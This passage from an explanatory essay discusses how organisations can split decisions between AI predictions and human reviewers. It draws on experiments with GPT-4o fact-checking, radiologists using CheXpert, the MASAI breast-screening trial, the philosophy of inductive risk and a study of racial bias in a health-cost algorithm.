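| First radiologist | 18 | 17 |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 |

All three radiologists cleared a larger share of the healthy patients than of the ill ones, so their opinions contained useful information, but a hospital should not necessarily follow their verdicts. Following the first radiologist would avoid 18 false alarms but miss 17 collapsed lungs, which is worthwhile only if a miss is hardly any worse than a false alarm. The hospital might do better by using a radiologist's opinion to adjust the probability of a collapsed lung, then applying its own threshold.

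The radiologists saw only the X-rays, which the algorithms also had, so their advantage in this group came from reading the images differently. A newer algorithm might remove that advantage. The study also treated the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the apparent skill of the radiologists being tested could be agreement among people with the same training.

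In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. But among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, people's guesses were still related to whether the group had succeeded. An organisation that compared only the two accuracy figures would have concluded that people's guesses added no information to the algorithm's.

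The method measures success by squared error, which Alur and colleagues acknowledge doesn't capture goals such as fairness. This matters if an organisation has records of what its experts decided but not of what they predicted. A doctor who predicts illness well but treats frail patients at a lower probability of illness may make decisions that are unrelated to who is ill. A clear relationship between decisions and outcomes is evidence that the expert has information, but the expert may have information even without one.

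### When the recommendation changes the payoffs

An algorithm's advice can also give people personal reasons to avoid some decisions. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* gives the examples of a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment and a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure. Either of them may follow advice they think is wrong.

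Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who would normally detain anyone with a risk above 10% might release a defendant with a 15% risk if the algorithm recommends it, because the judge can then share the blame. The decision would be recorded as agreement, although the judge still disagrees with the court's threshold.

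Override rates may also depend on how an organisation introduces an algorithm. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) criticise studies, including the hiring study, that treat a person's willingness to follow advice as a fixed trait or a result of private information. They suggest that people may follow an algorithm more if it advises them in most cases, and less if it flags too many cases as high risk or makes visible mistakes.

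One trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed a judge the risk score only in even-numbered cases. If a judge ignores such scores until they appear in more than 60% of cases, a trial like this would find no effect, even if showing the scores in every case would change many decisions. Raji and Liu's evidence comes from models and simulations, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

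The bank could learn more from its overrides by asking analysts to write down their own probability of fraud before they see the AI's recommendation. If an analyst refuses a payment, the bank can then tell whether the analyst expected fraud or was applying a lower threshold. It can check the analyst's probabilities against what happened to similar payments that went through. If the analyst applied a different threshold, it is up to whoever sets the bank's payoffs to decide whether that threshold is right.

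## Experiments on dividing cases between AI and people

Court and hospital records show what people decided, but rarely what they would have decided with different advice. An experiment can give similar cases to people alone, to an AI alone and to people who see the AI's prediction. An organisation can use the results to choose which cases to automate without guessing how its reviewers will react to the AI.

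There are too many possible arrangements to test them all. The organisation could automate any range of cases, and on the rest it could show people the AI's exact probability, a rough version of it or nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring a single curve and using it to predict how each arrangement would perform. (Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, is not the Ajay Agrawal who helped to develop the split between prediction and judgement.)

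### The V(x) curve

Suppose a calibrated AI gives a probability x that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 50% and false otherwise, so its chance of being right is max(x, 1 − x). For example, it is right 90% of the time when x is 90%, and 80% of the time when x is 20%.

V(x) is the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. The person may know something the AI doesn't, or be able to look it up. If every mistake is equally bad, the organisation should automate a case when

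max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

V(x) would never drop below max(x, 1 − x) if people used the AI's probability perfectly. Someone who sees 90% can be right 90% of the time just by agreeing with the AI, and anything else they know can only help.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown. For example, people who see 70% should be equally accurate whether the AI gave every statement 70%, or gave half of them 50% and half 90% and reported the average. If this assumption holds, V(x) and a list of the AI's probabilities are enough to predict the accuracy of any arrangement.

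### Checking facts with GPT-4o

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. About 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against the labels. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a better chance of winning $20 if their probabilities were accurate.

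In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with GPT-4o's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%, but they did well on different statements:

| GPT-4o's probability that the statement is true | GPT-4o alone is right | A person who sees the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
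| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The person does better than GPT-4o between 33% and 69% and worse outside that range, so the best policy is to give people the cases within it and automate the rest.

The curve bends upwards at both ends, so people do best when they see the AI's exact probabilities rather than blurred ones. If people saw the average of 52.5% for two statements that GPT-4o had put at 24% and 81%, their accuracy would fall from an average of 76% to about 63%. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it was at 50%, but this did too little harm to justify hiding its confidence. Athey and colleagues' theoretical case for a deliberately less accurate AI does not hold here.

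In the second stage, in September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
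| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, so human review helped. But once GPT-4o had handled the confident cases, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). V(x) is fairly flat in the middle, where people learn little from seeing that GPT-4o gave "true" a probability of 45% or 60%. Hiding the probability also saved time, because the best policy that hides it automates slightly more cases. People spent an average of 16 seconds per statement, including the automated ones, compared with 20 when they saw the probability.

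GPT-4o's predictions were much more useful when people had to decide every case. They raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and showing them as three rough levels worked as well as showing exact figures. Even so, people with this help did slightly worse than GPT-4o would have done alone.

All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for GPT-4o are also a little easier for people. The method's assumption is therefore not exactly right, but the error didn't change which policies did best.

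### Too much confidence in their own information

Participants could have done better on the confident cases by copying GPT-4o. They might have distrusted it, or they might have trusted themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations by estimating how people combine the two sources:

log-odds of the conclusion = b × log-odds from the AI + d × log-odds from the person's own information

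The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. If the two sources are independent and the statement was initially equally likely to be true or false, the correct weights b and d are both 1. Participants' weights were about 0.8 for b and 1.6 for d.

Suppose GPT-4o gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, but a participant's own search suggests 30%. The correct combined probability is 63%, so the participant should call the statement true. With the participants' weights, it is 44%, so the participant calls the statement false.

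In a more flexible version of the analysis, overconfidence was also the larger problem. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of GPT-4o would have added only 0.1. Participants' stated probabilities are consistent with this explanation, since the statements they said were definitely false were true 29% of the time.

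An organisation might try to compensate by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by displaying 100% whenever the real figure is at least 75%. The researchers calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the display. Once people learned what the display meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted if the real figures were shown.

Asking people for their own probability first and combining it with GPT-4o's in a statistical model would not have helped much either. The best such combination was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best policy in the experiment.

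### Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. No new participants were necessary, because V(x) describes people. The researchers applied the old curve to Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements:

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything and see its probability | Best division | Share sent to people |
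|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

When Sol has web access, 13.9% of statements would still go to people, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of these statements are near the edge of the range where people do better, so people barely beat Sol on them. Having people decide everything would now lose 3.4 points.

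The V(x) rule sends a case to a person however small the gain, because it doesn't account for the person's time. At the roughly 45 seconds that participants spent on each statement, people would need about 26 minutes for each extra correct answer with Sol, up from about 15 minutes with GPT-4o. An organisation that paid for this time might well automate every case.

Even the 0.4 points may be too high. In 2024, participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they had information it lacked. Sol can search too, and statements on which its confidence is still low after a search may also be hard for people. If so, the old V(x) would overstate how well people do on the cases they get.

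Errors in the labels also matter more as the AI improves. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the label and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held generally, fewer than half of Sol's apparent errors would be real, and a gain of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from flaws in the labels.

### Radiologists who read the same image as the AI

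The fact-checking experiment used amateurs, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 model that uses only the image. The researchers judged everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

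CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to CheXpert's but did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The predictions helped when CheXpert gave a disease a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. Someone who reasons correctly can ignore an uncertain prediction, so it can't harm them.

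The radiologists gave CheXpert's evidence a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. In the earlier example, where the AI's evidence points to 80% and the person's to 30%, these weights give an estimate of 40%. That is close to the amateurs' 44%, but the radiologists reach it by discounting the AI, whereas the amateurs overrate their own knowledge. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

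The second mistake was to treat CheXpert's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. A shadow on the X-ray might make a radiologist suspect disease and also raise CheXpert's probability to 40%. If the disease is uncommon, 40% is well above its usual rate, so the radiologist takes the prediction as further evidence of disease and counts the shadow twice.

The researchers then worked out the cheapest way to divide the cases, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For one group of lung findings, the AI should decide almost everything if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, and they should decide most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. CheXpert is old. A newer model would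 probably take a larger share of cases, but it would not by itself stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

### When advice helps and when it harms

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain these results by splitting the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

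The first part can be large even when neither the person nor the AI is much use alone. Suppose 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the ill patients and 1% of the healthy ones. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both examine the patient and flag it, and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%, which could justify treatment.

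The value falls as the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. Amin and colleagues consider someone who doesn't notice the overlap and treats the AI as an independent source. Suppose this person has 40 equally useful pieces of evidence, and that both the person and the AI have background knowledge worth another 10. With the person's average squared error when working alone set at 100, the model gives:

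| Pieces of evidence the AI has | AI alone | Person with AI, 20% overlap | Person with AI, 80% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 89 | 106 |
| 20 | 167 | 80 | 104 |
| 40 | 100 | 65 | 95 |
| 50 | 83 | 60 | 90 |

At 80% overlap, an AI with 10 pieces of evidence has only two that the person lacks. The person counts the other eight twice, which hurts more than the two new pieces help. Advice from the AI is the best option when it has 40 pieces, but the AI does better alone when it has 50. At 95% overlap, advice is never the best option. The person should work alone until the AI has about as much evidence as they do, and then the AI should take over.

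In this model, advice can harm the person only if they already know more than half of the AI's evidence. This fits the two experiments. The radiologists and CheXpert looked at the same image, while the fact-checkers' unaided answers were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's after the researchers controlled for whether each statement was true.

Amin and colleagues point out that the V(x) method's central assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. The bank's fraud analysts see much of the same payment record as the AI. The bank could therefore use V(x) to shortlist policies, but it should test the one it picks before relying on it.

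### Results across a hundred experiments

The two experiments are fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, reports that combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks at which people outperform AI.

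When the fact-checkers decided every case with GPT-4o's help, they beat people without AI by about 3.5 points but fell slightly short of GPT-4o alone, so the combination failed by this demanding standard. An organisation should compare assisted people with unaided people if the law or its own policy requires a person to decide, and with the AI alone if it is free to automate.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) argues that the average is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. It re-examines the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and finds somewhat better results where participants were told the right answer after each case. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't.

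Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that feedback was the cause. In the fact-checking experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every statement and still gave too much weight to their own information. Thirty or forty statements may be too few to correct overconfidence, and a bank that rarely learns whether its refusals were right can't give its analysts even that much feedback.

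### Letting an AI decide how many radiologists read a scan

Sweden's MASAI trial divided cases in a working breast-screening programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either standard screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

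About 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, so every 100 scans needed about 110 readings instead of 200. This is consistent with the 44% reduction in reading workload that the trial reported.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

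Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results were enough to show that the lighter workload had not increased missed cancers by more than the trial's margin allowed.

The risk score seems to have sent most of the scans with cancer to a second radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later study of Norwegian scans, reported that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

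The MASAI trial can't separate the benefit of this sorting from the benefit of advice because, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. The fact-checking experiment could compare selective automation with and without advice, but MASAI had no group in which the AI sorted the scans without advising the radiologists. Perhaps advice helps more in screening, where a radiologist can easily overlook a small mark but can check it once the software points it out.

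At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial tested how much human review a scan needs, not full automation. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, came closer to testing full automation by comparing AI alone with two radiologists. The AI found 98% as many cancers as the radiologists did, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%.

### What counted as a right answer

All these studies score people and AI against an answer the researchers treat as known: a label, a panel's opinion or a later cancer diagnosis. They mainly test who predicts better. The fact-checkers did not have to work out payoffs, because they earned the same 35 cents for recognising a true statement as for recognising a false one. Agarwal and colleagues note that the statements were politically neutral and that participants had the same aim as the researchers, apart from the effort involved.

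Different payoffs could reverse the division of cases. Suppose a website considers it three times as bad to pass a false statement as to reject a true one. Among statements that GPT-4o rates as 81% likely to be true, GPT-4o is right about 81% and people are right about 79%, so the accuracy rule automates them. GPT-4o passes them all, and because 19% are false, the average loss per statement is 3 × 0.19 = 0.57.

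The average loss from people's decisions depends on which mistakes make up the 21% they get wrong. If they only ever reject true statements, it is 0.21. If they pass every false statement and reject a few true ones, it is 0.59. Nearly all of that range is below GPT-4o's 0.57, so the website should probably send these statements to people. V(x) isn't enough to be sure, because it counts both kinds of mistake together. The website could measure a new curve using its own payoffs, but it would have to choose them first.

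The radiology study went further than the others by estimating payoffs from the radiologists' own decisions. The typical radiologist acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed disease, which implies recommending treatment or follow-up when the probability of disease is above one in three. Patients may weigh the two errors differently. The researchers didn't settle on a dollar cost for a missed diagnosis, and the radiologists' share of cases ranged from almost none to about half depending on the cost used.

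Health services face a similar choice when they use the MASAI trial. Its interim results, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, showed that for every 1,000 women screened, the AI group had about one more cancer detected and about two more women called back for tests. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, though *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the pattern of extra cancers in MASAI as more consistent with a real benefit. A health service can use the trial to estimate how many more women would be diagnosed with cancer and how many more called back, but it has to decide for itself how many unnecessary tests and treatments an earlier diagnosis is worth.

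## Value judgements inside the prediction

In all the review rules so far, the AI supplies a probability and people supply the payoffs. If those roles are fully separate, a bank can treat its fraud model as a source of facts and make value judgements only when it sets the threshold. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists can likewise leave value judgements to the people who use their results.

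### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. He thought the usual arguments for this view were weak. Values do affect which problems scientists study, for example, but an opponent can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science begins. Rudner's argument is about the science itself:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
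2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We should want to be surer that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound.

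The reasoning behind the bank's decision threshold shows how much surer a scientist should be when wrongly accepting a hypothesis would be worse. If wrongly accepting it is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should accept it when its probability is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 99.9% if selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, and 80% if selling bad buckles is 4 times as bad as throwing away good ones.

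### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) rejects the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, the decision will be wrong for one of the two uses. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use.

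In Jeffrey's solution, the scientist gives the doctor and the vet the same probability, and each applies their own values. Agrawal and colleagues applied this split between prediction and judgement to AI about sixty years later.

Jeffrey admitted that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without saying how probable they are, and that the difficulties with his view might be fatal. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, notes that Jeffrey's main point was that scientists should not accept hypotheses, and that he proposed reporting probabilities only because that seemed to follow. A fraud model fits Jeffrey's view better than a physics textbook does, because it gives every payment a probability of being fraudulent.

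### When a machine reports the probability

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that saying a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypothesis, including that one.

For a single output from a machine, I think Jeffrey wins.

Calculating a 4% probability for a payment doesn't require accepting a hypothesis. But Rudner's point still applies to the model as a whole, because someone at the bank had to decide that its probabilities were accurate enough to use. Tests on past payments can't prove that they are, and how much testing is enough depends on how much harm inaccurate probabilities would do. Sterkenburg considers this decision a natural place to apply the argument from inductive risk.

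Douglas (2000) makes a different objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of rats dosed with dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree on every slide and settled the doubtful ones by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

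In a study of rats given dioxin, a pathologist who calls every doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer, at some risk to the public, while one who calls them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, but the higher doses also caused liver damage that the pathologists could see, which could reveal which rats had received them.

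Douglas's objection applies fully to a machine that reports probabilities. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 slides, of which 10 clearly show tumours and 10 are doubtful. If the pathologists label the doubtful slides healthy, a calibrated model will give an average probability of cancer of 10%. If they label them cancerous, it will give 20%. Each model is calibrated against its own labels, and a regulator who sees only the probabilities can't undo the pathologists' choice.

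A defender of Jeffrey could ask the developer to keep the votes, so that a slide with four votes out of seven counts as 57% cancerous. This preserves more of the doubt and is a good idea where several experts have labelled each case. But somebody still has to decide what the pathologists should count as a tumour.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their advice. The same concern applies to software that displays "high risk" instead of 34%, because someone chose the threshold for "high risk".

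Brown writes in *For Values in Science* that philosophers who specialise in the subject have nearly reached a consensus that value-free science is untenable. Some still disagree. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas fails to refute Jeffrey, and Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers a new defence of Jeffrey's reply. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, argue that setting thresholds by social values runs into the same difficulties as setting them without those values.

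Some of the disagreement is about how idealised we assume the scientist to be. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that a perfect scientist in an idealised Bayesian setting need not make value judgements of this kind. That may be right, but developers have limited time and data, so they have to settle many questions without including every doubt in the final probability.

Recent work applies the debate to machine learning. Johnson argued in 2024 that learning algorithms can't be value-free even in principle, because data never determine a general conclusion without further assumptions. Sterkenburg replies that an assumption can simply be a belief about the world. Someone who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can generalise from a single sample of a salt without relying on any values. But he agrees that developers inevitably make value judgements when they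 turn such beliefs into a working system.

### Predicting cost instead of need

The choice of what to predict can matter more than how well the model predicts it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems used to find patients for an extra-care programme. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

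The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The scores were much less accurate as a measure of health than as a prediction of cost. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill they were.

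Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the qualifying score with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the qualifying group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real algorithm would have to predict, so the researchers also trained three new algorithms on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each one scored highest:

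| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at finding what its developers had designed it to find. Choosing between them requires a judgement about whether the programme exists to save money or to help the sickest people. It also requires a factual belief about how closely cost matches illness, and a developer who wanted to help the sickest could have chosen cost because they were wrong about this.

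The hospital couldn't have solved the problem by changing its threshold. Admitting the top 5% instead of the top 3% would help more people, but the algorithm would still rank patients by cost. Payoffs applied after the prediction can't restore a distinction that the prediction target left out. Similarly, changing the risk threshold can't make a bail algorithm's predictions include harm to a defendant's family.

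### Umbrellas at a protest

Developers also choose which states a system can tell apart. This is one way to understand the disagreement on Justified Posteriors about the sprinkler that stays off because protesters are carrying umbrellas. Goldfarb blamed the prediction. Co-host Andrey Fradkin added that a current AI model could check the forecast and read the news. Fradkin's point supports Goldfarb, since more information would fix the mistake.

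Benzell suspected judgement because he thought the skill lay in dividing the world into the right categories. This argument has some merit. A gardener deciding whether to water plants needs to know only whether it is raining, because a protest doesn't affect whether they need water. But a protest matters to a shopkeeper deciding whether to open. A system that distinguishes only rain from no rain could be perfectly accurate and still useless to the shopkeeper. Choosing which states to distinguish takes judgement because the choice depends on the payoffs.

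Goldfarb's answer is better for the sprinkler, though, because rain and no rain were the right categories for the plants, and the system picked the wrong one.

Benzell also tried a harder example, based on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction. Suppose "bleen" things are green until 2029 and blue afterwards. No amount of data collected before 2029 can distinguish a bleen object from a green one. Goldfarb again called mistaking one for the other a prediction failure, and said that deciding whether the difference mattered took judgement. This fits Sterkenburg's point about assumptions. Expecting grass to stay green goes beyond the data, but it is a belief about grass, not about how much its colour matters.

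### Loss, data and accuracy

A model learns by reducing its training loss, a number that measures how bad its errors are. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that the choice of loss sets the goal of learning, and that developers of a safety system may choose one that penalises harmful errors more. The probabilities the model produces can then reflect how harmful an error would be as well as how likely an outcome is.

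Suppose 4% of a certain kind of payment are fraudulent. A model trained to reduce ordinary squared error will learn to give these payments a probability of 4%. But the developer knows that the bank considers a missed fraud nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and weights the errors accordingly. The model then chooses the score q that minimises

9 × 0.04 × (1 − q)² + 0.96 × q²

The answer is about 27%. If the bank takes this for a probability and applies its usual threshold of 10%, it will refuse payments that it should approve, because it has counted its payoffs twice. The bank could use the weighted scores correctly with a threshold of 50%, but only if the developer tells it about the weights. Jeffrey's division of labour works better when developers train for accurate probabilities and leave the payoffs to the user. (Systems trained on people's preferences have human values in the target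 itself.)

The training data also affect who gets good predictions. Sterkenburg describes an early system for reading handwritten digits, which learned from postcodes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York. Its developers reported errors on writing styles missing from the training data. He also recounts Johnson's example of a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms, so women took doses that were too high.

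Collecting more data reduces errors, but somebody has to decide how much to spend and on whom. Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, and that with 50 rats at each dose it could not detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Developers face the same problem with small groups of customers. Suppose the bank can afford to investigate 10,000 past payments, 5% of payments come from foreign visitors, and the fraud rate is about 4% for everyone:

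| Payments investigated | Standard error for residents | Standard error for visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 from residents, 500 from visitors | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 from each | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The equal split makes the estimate for visitors much more precise and the estimate for residents slightly less precise. The bank may prefer the first plan if it cares only about the average payment, but it may prefer the equal split if a wrongful refusal is much worse for a visitor with no other card. Goldfarb similarly said on the podcast that the people who build a model judge which parts are worth improving, and that AI spreads their judgement to everyone who uses it.

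### Reviewing the design

A person who reviews outputs one at a time is unlikely to notice a poorly chosen target. Patients with high predicted costs did tend to have high costs, so the health algorithm's individual predictions did not look wrong. The problem was a difference between groups of patients with the same score, which a doctor could not see by looking at one patient.

The hospital did have human review. The software referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who received further information about them and considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with those whom other methods would have chosen:

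| Method of choosing the same number of patients | Black patients among those chosen |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% |
| At random from patients with similar cost scores | 18.3% |
| Sickest by predicted health, from patients with similar cost scores | 26.9% |
| Sickest by predicted health, from all patients | 29.2% |

The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the result doesn't reflect the doctors' skill alone. But even excellent doctors could not have helped patients whose scores were too low for the software to refer them.

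Changing the prediction target reduced the racial disparity far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This kind of review has to start early. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a target, and that such problems can stay hidden if ethical review begins only after training. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* therefore starts with questions about a model's definition and design. The paper applies the checklist to four models that predict whether patients will return to hospital, and finds that all four measured use of care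 instead of need for it.

Comparing prediction targets doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, to test a method for choosing between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as the target.

It is less clear who should make the choice. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that concern for society is a reason not to ask individual scientists to weigh the social consequences of their work. This supports having whoever sets the bank's payoffs also approve the target and the training loss, instead of leaving them to an engineer.

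Those reviewers will need evidence beyond the outcome the model is trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had records of patients' health as well as their costs. If the bank's model learns about fraud from customers' complaints, it will treat people who rarely check their statements as safer than they are, and comparing its predictions with later complaints won't reveal the mistake. The bank would have to ask a sample of customers who never complained whether they recognised their payments.

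## Whether AI can predict human judgement

If AI could work out payoffs as well as probabilities, organisations would have less reason to keep reviewers for their judgement. Agrawal and colleagues conceded that this might happen in the conclusion to *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They point out that when a person steps in because of a hidden cost, the intervention becomes data. After enough interventions, the machine may infer when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action in similar circumstances. For example, if a loan officer kept stopping loans to businesses that compete with the bank's oldest customers, the AI could learn the pattern, and nobody would then have to read those applications to find the problem.

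A log of interventions is an incomplete record of judgement, though. When predictions are perfect, only hidden costs change the bank's decisions, so the log never includes hidden opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues suggest sometimes withholding the prediction so that the machine can learn about those opportunities too. The log also contains people's mistakes. An AI trained to imitate the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would mostly learn to do worse than the algorithm the judges overrode.

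### What past decisions can teach

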